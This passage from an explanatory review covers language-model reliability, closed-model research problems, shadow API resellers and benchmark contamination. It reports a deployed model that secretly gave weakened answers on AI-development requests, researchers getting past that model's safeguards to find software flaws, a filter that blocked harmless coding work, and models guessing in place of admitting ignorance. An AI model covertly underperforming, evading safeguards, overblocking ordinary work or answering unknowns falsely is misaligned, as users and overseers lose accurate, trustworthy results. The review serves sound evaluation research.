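The main limit of the study is its narrow range of tasks. With only 26 airline tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The researchers also used only one scaffold per benchmark (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results), and a different scaffold could produce a different profile. They acknowledge that a language model is an imperfect judge of rule violations, and that other people might reasonably choose other measures. They also set the models to the least random output where they could, which may make agents look more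 reliable than they are in ordinary use. I would put more weight on the finding that accuracy and reliability can diverge than on the size of the gap. Stronger models have appeared since the study.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Google researchers tested some of those stronger models in a paper published in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines how often models fail at simple tasks, even as the same models win programming contests and help to prove famous conjectures. In one task, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those at the front with no steam rising from them.

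The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains an original question and three variants that change the names, wording or images but keep the same logic. A model answers every question six times, without tools. The researchers then calculate the chance that sixteen answers, four to each question in a family, would all be correct. For each question, they count the ways to choose four correct answers from the model's six, and divide by 15, the number of ways to choose any four. A single mistake lowers the result from 1 to one third. They multiply the results for the four questions to get the family's score.

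| Model | One answer correct | At least one of sixteen correct | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

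The first five models in the table, the best of the 18 in the main comparison, answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt but averaged 86% when all sixteen answers had to be right.

Some drop is inevitable, because small error rates add up over repeated answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every answer, it would get all sixteen right only 70% of the time. Its actual score is much higher, at 92.4%, because most of its mistakes are on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Asking it the same question again rarely changes the result, so it would count as highly consistent by the measure in the previous study. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes.

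A model's blind spots are hard to predict from its answers to similar questions. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family of four similar questions, it usually had trouble with only one and solved the other three every time. Different models often shared a weakness. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. A company that uses a second model to check the first should therefore not assume that their errors are independent. Pan and colleagues give a similar warning about teams of agents built on one model.

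About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging an arrow's direction. Letting a model reason for longer helped much more with text than with images. Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all sixteen answers rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

The exam does not measure how often models fail at everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the selection was not aimed at those models in particular. People also did less well in the comparison than the title suggests. Human testers, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' score on a single attempt. Nobody tested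 whether a person could get all sixteen right.

Google also had a stake in the results. A Gemini model graded the answers, and Gemini had generated most of the images, although OpenAI's models took the top two places. Refusals counted as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by more than four points. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of the questions and withheld the other 432 to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can check only part of the exam.

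### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate. Software normally picks each token partly at random, favoring more probable tokens, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Kelly and colleagues used each provider's default settings. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero, except for reasoning models, which do not offer the setting, and still found that results varied.

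In September 2025, Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained on its research blog, *Connectionism*, why a model can give different outputs for the same prompt at temperature zero. They ran one prompt 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different outputs. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) repeats this count.

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a calculator that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model performs a huge number of such additions for every token.

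This would not matter if the order were always the same. But a server processes requests from many users together, in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the server groups the additions. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes the article's main conclusion that answers vary mostly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size. A user's answer can thus depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The numerical differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers may then diverge further. An agent may run a different web search because of one different word.

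He's team rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the result. All 1,000 outputs then matched, though the change added about 34% overhead, according to Morph. The team published its code and demonstrated it on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. People who run such a model on their own hardware can apply the same fix, while customers of a closed model have to wait for the provider to do it.

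The fix makes a model repeatable but not more accurate, so a wrong answer will be the same each time the prompt is repeated. It also doesn't keep answers consistent when the prompt is reworded, because a reworded prompt is a different input.

### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

Until models are perfect, reliability has to be measured separately from accuracy, because two agents with equal accuracy can differ in reliability as much as the steady and the erratic agent do. One objection is that better models will make this unnecessary, since a model that is always right is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant in practice. Agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

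The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because capability does seem to bring a good deal of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues describe their dimensions as independent of capability, but some of the measures are tied to accuracy. An agent that always reports full confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it can raise its predictability just by getting more answers right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the ranking of the 18 models hardly changes when all sixteen answers have to be correct.

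The size of the differences still matters to anyone choosing a model. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen answers must be right. The first gap might not matter to a writer who reads every draft, but the second could rule a model out for work that nobody checks. Rabanser and colleagues recommend holding agents to a higher standard the more independently they work. In their view, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

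OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, however capable models become, because some real-world questions have no answer that anyone could find. A reliable model has to recognise these questions and decline to answer. Pan and colleagues likewise count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person.

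### Why models guess

Models often guess rather than decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some of the false statements models make to pre-training. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only by seeing it. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a base model's error rate on such facts will be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. This explains why a base model makes things up, but not why later training fails to teach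 it to say "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models for encouraging them to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore tends to produce one that guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May 2026, makes the same case.

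Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. The examiner picks a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero. With confidence *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The −*pt* on both sides cancels, leaving *p* > *t*. The model therefore gains by answering only when its confidence *p* is above the threshold *t*.

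At a threshold *t* of 0.5, a mistake loses one point. At 0.75 it loses three (the 2025 paper mistakenly gives two), and at 0.9 it loses nine. At *t* = 0, mistakes lose no points, as in ordinary grading, so guessing never lowers the score. An examiner could set a high threshold for medical questions and a low one for pub quizzes, and see whether the same model adjusts its behaviour.

The argument that grading gives models an incentive to guess is simple and hard to dispute, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much of the guessing in any real model comes from grading. They reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. The chart fits their account, though other features of the reinforcement learning could have caused the same change.

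They also doubt that another specialised test for made-up answers would achieve much, because developers compete on the main benchmarks, where honesty would still lose them points. The scoring of those benchmarks would have to change. *Humanity's First Exam*, which came out more than a year later, still gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer.

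## What can be concluded from studying a closed model?

All 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested for reliability are closed, so the scores describe whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were serving when the tests ran. Readers usually also want to know whether the model will behave the same way next month, whether it is better than a rival, and why. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues found that a closed model can support few of these conclusions. The model behind a name may change or disappear (the versioning problem). Its behaviour may come from other parts of the product (the credit assignment problem). The company also withholds information that many tests need (the information restriction problem).

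### Which research goals a closed model can serve

How much these problems matter depends on what a researcher is trying to show. To prove that some system can do a task at all, one success is enough. Closed models are also fine for producing solutions that people can check by other means. If a chatbot suggests a mathematical proof, a mathematician can verify each step, and the proof stays valid after the chatbot has gone. Conclusions about how a model will behave in future, or why it behaves as it does, need more:

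| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle: requires a fix for versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle: requires fixes for versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle: requires fixes for all three problems | Yes |
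| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes: may also require training data or code |

"Only in principle" means that a company could create the right conditions but, as far as Michaelov and colleagues know, none has. To fix versioning, for example, a company would have to let users choose an exact version, keep that version available for a reasonable period, and give some assurance that it was doing both. The "yes" answers for open-weight models concern only access, not whether a test is well designed.

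### The prime-number dispute

A past result helps predict a model's behaviour only if the next request reaches the same model. Companies update their models, sometimes without announcing it, and retire old ones. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two researchers may get different behaviour from the same product on the same day.

The best-known evidence of such changes comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered side by side through its API. In the first version of the study, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version of GPT-4 got 97.6% right and the June version got 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

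Many people took this to mean that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they gave the models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime too, while the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing. In one of the published responses, GPT-4 listed every prime it needed to divide 19,997 by, then called the number prime without doing any of the divisions.

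Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Companies regularly fine-tune the model afterwards, which changes the capabilities it displays in response to a given prompt. Large changes in behaviour are therefore to be expected even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The test behind this apparent decline in GPT-4 used much easier composites than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which excluded numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in 5 or an even digit. A model that called those numbers composite and all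 others prime would get all the primes right and about 67% of the composites, or roughly 84% overall. GPT-4's March score of 84.0% is therefore not evidence that it could do anything harder than check the last digit.

In another test in the revised study, Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers there were in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 becomes 1 + 9 = 10, which becomes 1 + 0 = 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. This result is harder to explain away because the question required a count, so a habit of answering "yes" or "no" could not produce a correct answer. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from over 2,000 characters to 10 because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step.

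This result fits the critics' distinction, since a model that has stopped writing out its working may still be able to do so. It also supports Chen and colleagues' practical point, because anyone whose software relied on that prompt would have received many more wrong answers in June. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such users would take little comfort from hearing that the model still had the ability. Researchers can no longer investigate what happened to GPT-3.5, because both versions have been withdrawn.

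### Changes under an unchanged name

The versions that Chen and colleagues tested were at least identified by date. In August and September 2025, however, some of Claude's answers got worse without Anthropic releasing a new version of the models concerned. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to faults in the systems that run the models.

One fault sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had long runs of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Another fault occasionally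 put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The share of misrouted requests also depended on where people bought access. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two researchers testing "Claude Sonnet 4" on the same day could therefore have received answers of different quality.

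Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The drop in accuracy may also have been too small to detect. If answers to misrouted requests were ten percentage points less accurate than the rest, overall accuracy would fall by 0.08 points with 0.8% of requests affected, and by 1.6 points with 16% affected, as in the worst hour. A test of 1,000 questions on which a model scores 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so even the larger drop could easily have gone undetected. Outside researchers face the same difficulty, and they cannot inspect the routing or verify the company's statement that it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

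Access to a closed model can also end suddenly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

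The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A researcher who ran half of a coding benchmark in early June and the other half in July would have tested two different systems under one name.

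### Is it the model or the product?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and only selected organisations can use it. If Mythos 5 does better than Fable 5 on a test of computer security, the difference comes from the safeguards rather than from training. Outsiders can conclude this because Anthropic disclosed how the two products differ. With most pairs of closed products, they cannot tell what causes a difference in scores.

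Michaelov and colleagues point out that even the method of choosing each token from the model's probabilities can change the answers substantially, and companies rarely state which method they use. Hidden system prompts also affect the answers, because models are very sensitive to small differences in wording. Claude is one of the few products whose developer publishes any of the system prompt.

Fable 5 also showed how a product can conceal what its model can do. At release, its 319-page system card (a document about a model's testing and safety) disclosed that the model would deliberately give weakened answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That is negligible for most users, but a benchmark about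 building the infrastructure to train large models might consist almost entirely of affected requests, and a low score would have looked like a lack of ability. Lambert, the open-model researcher, called the policy "anti-science".

Anthropic apologised the day after the release and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users would be told each time. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early company data in which more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch. In the rest, at least part of what the user read came from a different model.

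Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for outsiders to separate a closed model from the product around it. Companies could solve this by offering the model on its own, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3. Otherwise, researchers can study the whole product and give up on explaining its behaviour. Studying the whole product may be enough for a hospital choosing between two products, provided they stay the same, but not for a scientist who wants to know whether a particular training method worked.

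### Probabilities and internal states

Many tests of language models use the probabilities that a model assigns to different words, which developers of closed products mostly keep hidden. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" would be an unusual ending, but "water" would be physically absurd. With an open-weight model, researchers can check whether "leaves" gets a higher probability than "water", even if another word, such as "clothes", is the most probable.

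With a closed model, researchers would have to ask which of the two would make a better pillow. This is a different test because the model must also understand and answer a question. Asking a model to judge grammar, instead of comparing the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence, adds the same requirement. Previous work suggests that the question format favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so using it could make closed products look better than most open-weight models.

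Some APIs return the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now old, that has provided probabilities for words the researcher chooses. No closed model provides the internal states needed to study how it arrives at its answers.

Michaelov and colleagues also argue that hidden probabilities make it hard to know how confident a model is, for example in a medical diagnosis. A model can state its confidence, but the stated figure may not match the probability it computed. Hidden probabilities are less of an obstacle to measuring reliability than to finding out what a model has learned, because researchers can compare stated confidence with how often the model is right, as Rabanser and colleagues did.

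### Unofficial services that sell access

A researcher may not be using the model named in their paper. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access everywhere, and many researchers find the official services too expensive, so some turn to unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs". The resellers sell access through their own accounts and do not document where they send the requests.

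To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues took 2,113 papers with published code from two major conferences in 2024. They identified 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. They then searched other published code for the web addresses of these shadow APIs, and eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Journals or peer-reviewed conferences had accepted 116 of these papers.

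The researchers then bought access to eight models from each of three popular services and compared these 24 offerings with the official versions. One check, a kind of fingerprinting, sends a model a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers match most closely. Eleven of the 24 offerings matched a model other than the one advertised. In a trial on six systems whose models the researchers knew, the method was right 96% of the time and flagged a correctly labelled system in 3% of cases. At that rate, at most about one of the eleven mismatches would be a false alarm. Another check, a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same source, found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

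In seven of the eleven failures, the closest match was another model from the same developer, sometimes a newer or larger one, so not every failure was a cheap model sold as an expensive one. For instance, one service's GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5. The other four most closely matched another developer's model. One supposed GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and did much worse on difficult mathematics than the official GPT-4o-mini.

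Fingerprinting matched two services offering GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model, but this identification is doubtful. The services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, a model similar in size to GLM-4-9B, solved just 3% of the problems. Either the services switched between models or the fingerprint was wrong.

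The largest drop in accuracy came from offerings that passed the fingerprint test. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly, but the same model bought from any of the three services answered only about 37% correctly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. Safety results also changed. Under one attack method, the official model scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions scored about 0.67, so a safety study that used a reseller would have underestimated the risk. Price did not predict how much accuracy a service lost.

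The people who wrote the 187 papers can't be sure which model produced their results, and neither can their readers. But this doesn't show that any particular paper is wrong. The audit covered three services in late 2025, and the researchers didn't repeat any of the published experiments.

Researchers who rent access to open-weight models still face this risk. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, yet four of the six DeepSeek offerings failed the fingerprint test. Michaelov and colleagues say that companies hosting open-weight models solve the versioning problem, but this is true only if the host runs the model it advertises. Researchers with enough hardware can avoid the risk by running the model themselves.

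### Should researchers avoid closed models?

In April 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared, Anna Rogers and others argued that researchers could not study closed models in a meaningful way. Willison, in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, quotes the rule that Rogers proposed, that a model that is "not open and reasonably reproducible" should not be a required baseline, meaning a system that authors must compare their own work with. Under this rule, authors could still test GPT-4, but reviewers could not insist on it. Michaelov and colleagues also cite Liesenfeld and colleagues (2023) among the researchers who question whether commercial systems belong in research at all.

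Others would allow closed models if authors gave a reason, a position stated in the title of a 2024 article by Palmer, Smith and Spirling, *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) urges psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise how they report their methods. Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist that asks whether a paper makes general claims about a model, whether others can obtain the identical system, and whether enough is known about it to support the claims. They want reviewers to be able to reject papers that use closed models without adequate justification.

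The main argument for studying closed products is that hundreds of millions of people use them. Michaelov and colleagues accept that studies of how chatbots affect people should therefore examine the chatbots people use. They also accept studying closed products in research on harm, since a harmful answer matters even if researchers cannot reproduce it a year later. Researchers studied gender bias in Google Translate, another closed commercial product, for similar reasons. If academics stopped testing closed products, most of the evidence about them would come from the companies that sell them.

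There are good reasons to study closed products, but they don't justify every use of them in research. Suppose researchers find that a popular chatbot gives women worse advice about salaries than it gives men. This is worth knowing, and they can report it as a finding about one product on certain dates. If the company's newer chatbot does better, that is too weak as evidence that larger models are less biased, because the researchers don't know how large either model is or what else the company changed.

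Convenience is another argument for closed models, because running a large open-weight model takes equipment and expertise. Michaelov and colleagues reply that an easy experiment is of little use if nobody can rely on the result. They also point to shared facilities, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, that give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

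### What dated versions, logs and repeated runs can fix

The simplest precaution for researchers who use a closed model is to request a dated version, which protects them from planned updates for as long as the company keeps that version. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept its versions for only a few months. Researchers also learn little about the rest of the system from the date. A dated version would not have revealed the faults that affected Claude in 2025 or kept Fable 5 available in June 2026.

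Detailed logs are useful even after a model is no longer available. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing the raw answers along with the service's address, the model's name, response times and token counts. Other researchers can't rerun an experiment from a log, but they can check how its results were interpreted. Narayanan and Kapoor found the skipped divisions in GPT-4's answers because Chen and colleagues had published those answers. Logs help with credit assignment only when the company reports what its product did. Willison notes that since Anthropic changed its policy, its API gives a reason when it refuses a flagged request, but a log from Fable 5's first day would have contained the weakened answers without any sign that they had been weakened.

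Repeated runs show how much the answers vary by chance. Zhang and colleagues advise at least three independent runs, with short identity checks every day or every few thousand requests. Three runs on one afternoon may all reach the same faulty server, so their timing matters. Repeating a fixed set of questions over several weeks, even only a hundred, would catch a change as large as the one between the two versions of GPT-4, but it would probably miss a fault that affected 1% of requests.

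Researchers can also estimate some of the hidden probabilities by running the same prompt many times. If a model completes a sentence with the same word in 300 runs out of 1,000, the product chooses that word about 30% of the time. This doesn't work for rare words, whose probabilities are needed for the test about Marissa's sweater. Many products never choose from the least probable tokens. Anthropic, for example, typically considers only the most probable tokens that together account for 99% or 99.9% of the total. If "leaves" and "water" both fall outside that group, neither will appear, however many times the prompt is run. The company could give selected researchers these probabilities without releasing the weights, but outsiders cannot work them out from the text.

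## What can be learned only when weights or training data are open?

Researchers who can download a model can do things with it that no closed product allows. In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed papers published between 2019 and 2024 to find out which of these things researchers do. They collected 258 papers that needed the weights of an open model, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and 137 that used closed models, mainly GPT-4 and Claude 3. They then sorted the ways researchers had used the models into eight categories.

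| Kind of use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a particular task | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examination | Analyse the weights and internal states | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compression | Shrink the model so that it runs on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Modification | Alter it in other ways, for example to handle longer texts | 16% | No |
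| Continued pre-training | Broaden its knowledge with large amounts of new text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merge models, or join a text model to an image model | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how it runs on particular chips or phones | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Send inputs and study the outputs | Not counted | Yes |

Many papers fall into more than one row. All 129 papers on GPT-4 or Claude 3 relied on prompting, and Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model, an older one from OpenAI. OpenAI's fine-tuning service limits the amount of data it accepts and provides only a few summary training figures. During the CSET project, the company cut the data limit from 1 GB to 512 MB, so a research plan that depended on the larger limit would have failed halfway through.

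The figures do not measure how much research depends on open weights. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, which partly explains the contrast between the two samples. They also searched for model names in titles and abstracts, favoured highly cited papers, and included few Chinese models. Companies that publish nothing are missing. The list of uses is more reliable than the percentages, because a technique that researchers have used on open models and that no API offers is good evidence that some research needs open weights, however few papers in the sample use it.

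None of the open models in the sample came with its pre-training data, so the study covers only what access to weights adds. Michaelov and colleagues note that weights are not always enough. A dispute that began in 2025 is an example of what can go wrong without the training data.

### A model that improved on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. They gave every answer a 50% chance of a reward instead of checking whether it was correct. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

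The same training did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also retested two published training methods that need few or no verified answers. Both worked on Qwen but often failed on the other families. Qwen had become the standard model for such experiments, so some researchers had probably credited their methods with gains that almost any reward would have produced.

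Shao and colleagues first looked for an explanation in how Qwen solves problems. The model often writes its solution as Python code, although it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they did not. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were random.

Their results also hint at another possible explanation, that Qwen had seen the older test questions in training and the random rewards merely made it better at recalling the answers. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 contest, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

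Alibaba had published only the weights of its Qwen models, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could not search the training data for the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they tested for contamination indirectly, by giving the models the first 60% of each question and letting them continue. In one case, they used an even shorter prompt, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". A general-purpose Qwen model completed the question word for word (it asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power) and gave the right answer, 7.

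| Given the first 60% of each question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: reproduced the rest exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gave the correct answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025): reproduced the rest exactly | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025): gave the correct answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench was released after the models, so they could not have memorised it. The drop from 54.6% on MATH-500 to zero on LiveMathBench is hard to explain unless Qwen's training data contained MATH-500 questions.

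Wu and colleagues then tried to show that contamination also caused the random-reward gains. They wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems and used them to train Qwen. Its results improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones. Part of the original gain also seems to have come from the format of the test. The untrained model did much better on MATH-500 without the usual chat formatting, and training mostly raised its score to that level.

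The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence than the completion test because it changed both the kind of problem and the way the correct reward was calculated, which now depended on how close an answer was instead of whether it was right. Later studies also found gains where contamination was unlikely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, obtained them with Llama models and with QwQ, another Alibaba model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that the gains depend on whether the model is already good at the task and do not require contamination.

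In the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues focus on a further explanation, the training algorithm. Random rewards should push a token's probability up as often as down, but the algorithm limits how far a probability can rise in one update, for example by a fifth. A probability of 0.5 can then rise only to 0.6. For a probability of 0.85 the limit is 1.02, which has no effect because no probability can exceed 1. Likely tokens therefore tend to become even likelier, and the model does more of what it already did. Shao and colleagues think this is mainly writing code, while Wu and colleagues think it is recalling answers. Chen and colleagues calculate that the effect is too small to matter.

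*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and settings. MATH-500 very likely leaked into Qwen's training data, but it is much less certain what share of the 21.4 points this explains.

Access to the weights allowed researchers to look for memorised answers inside the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that layers 18 to 20 of the Qwen2.5-Math models trigger the recall of an answer, and that later layers changed during training to use it. Interfering with these layers lowered scores on contaminated benchmarks but not on clean ones. The researchers could also increase or reduce the effect of contamination by strengthening or weakening particular units. The experiment supports the view that Qwen had memorised answers, but it cannot identify the documents they came from.

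### Searching the training data

With a fully open model, researchers can look for those documents. Ai2's OLMoTrace finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's answer word for word. This works well for a quotation or a repeated false claim, but it cannot find training examples that convey the same thing in different words.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data for Olmo 3 for examples that match benchmark questions in meaning but not in wording. One benchmark question, for instance, asks for a function that turns a nested list into a flat one, and the training data contained a different program that does the same job. A model that learns from that program has in effect practised the benchmark question, although a search for matching text would not connect the two.

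The researchers examined all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 260 GB in total. They used software to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. For each benchmark question, they took the closest matches and had a language model judge whether they were equivalent to the question. They found at least one equivalent for every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, which has harder programming problems.

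In a check against 190 pairs that people had labelled, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not equivalent. With 100 candidates for each question in each dataset, that rate could produce several false matches per question, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on a second check by a stronger model. The judge also missed some real equivalents, and 99% of the pre-training data was not searched.

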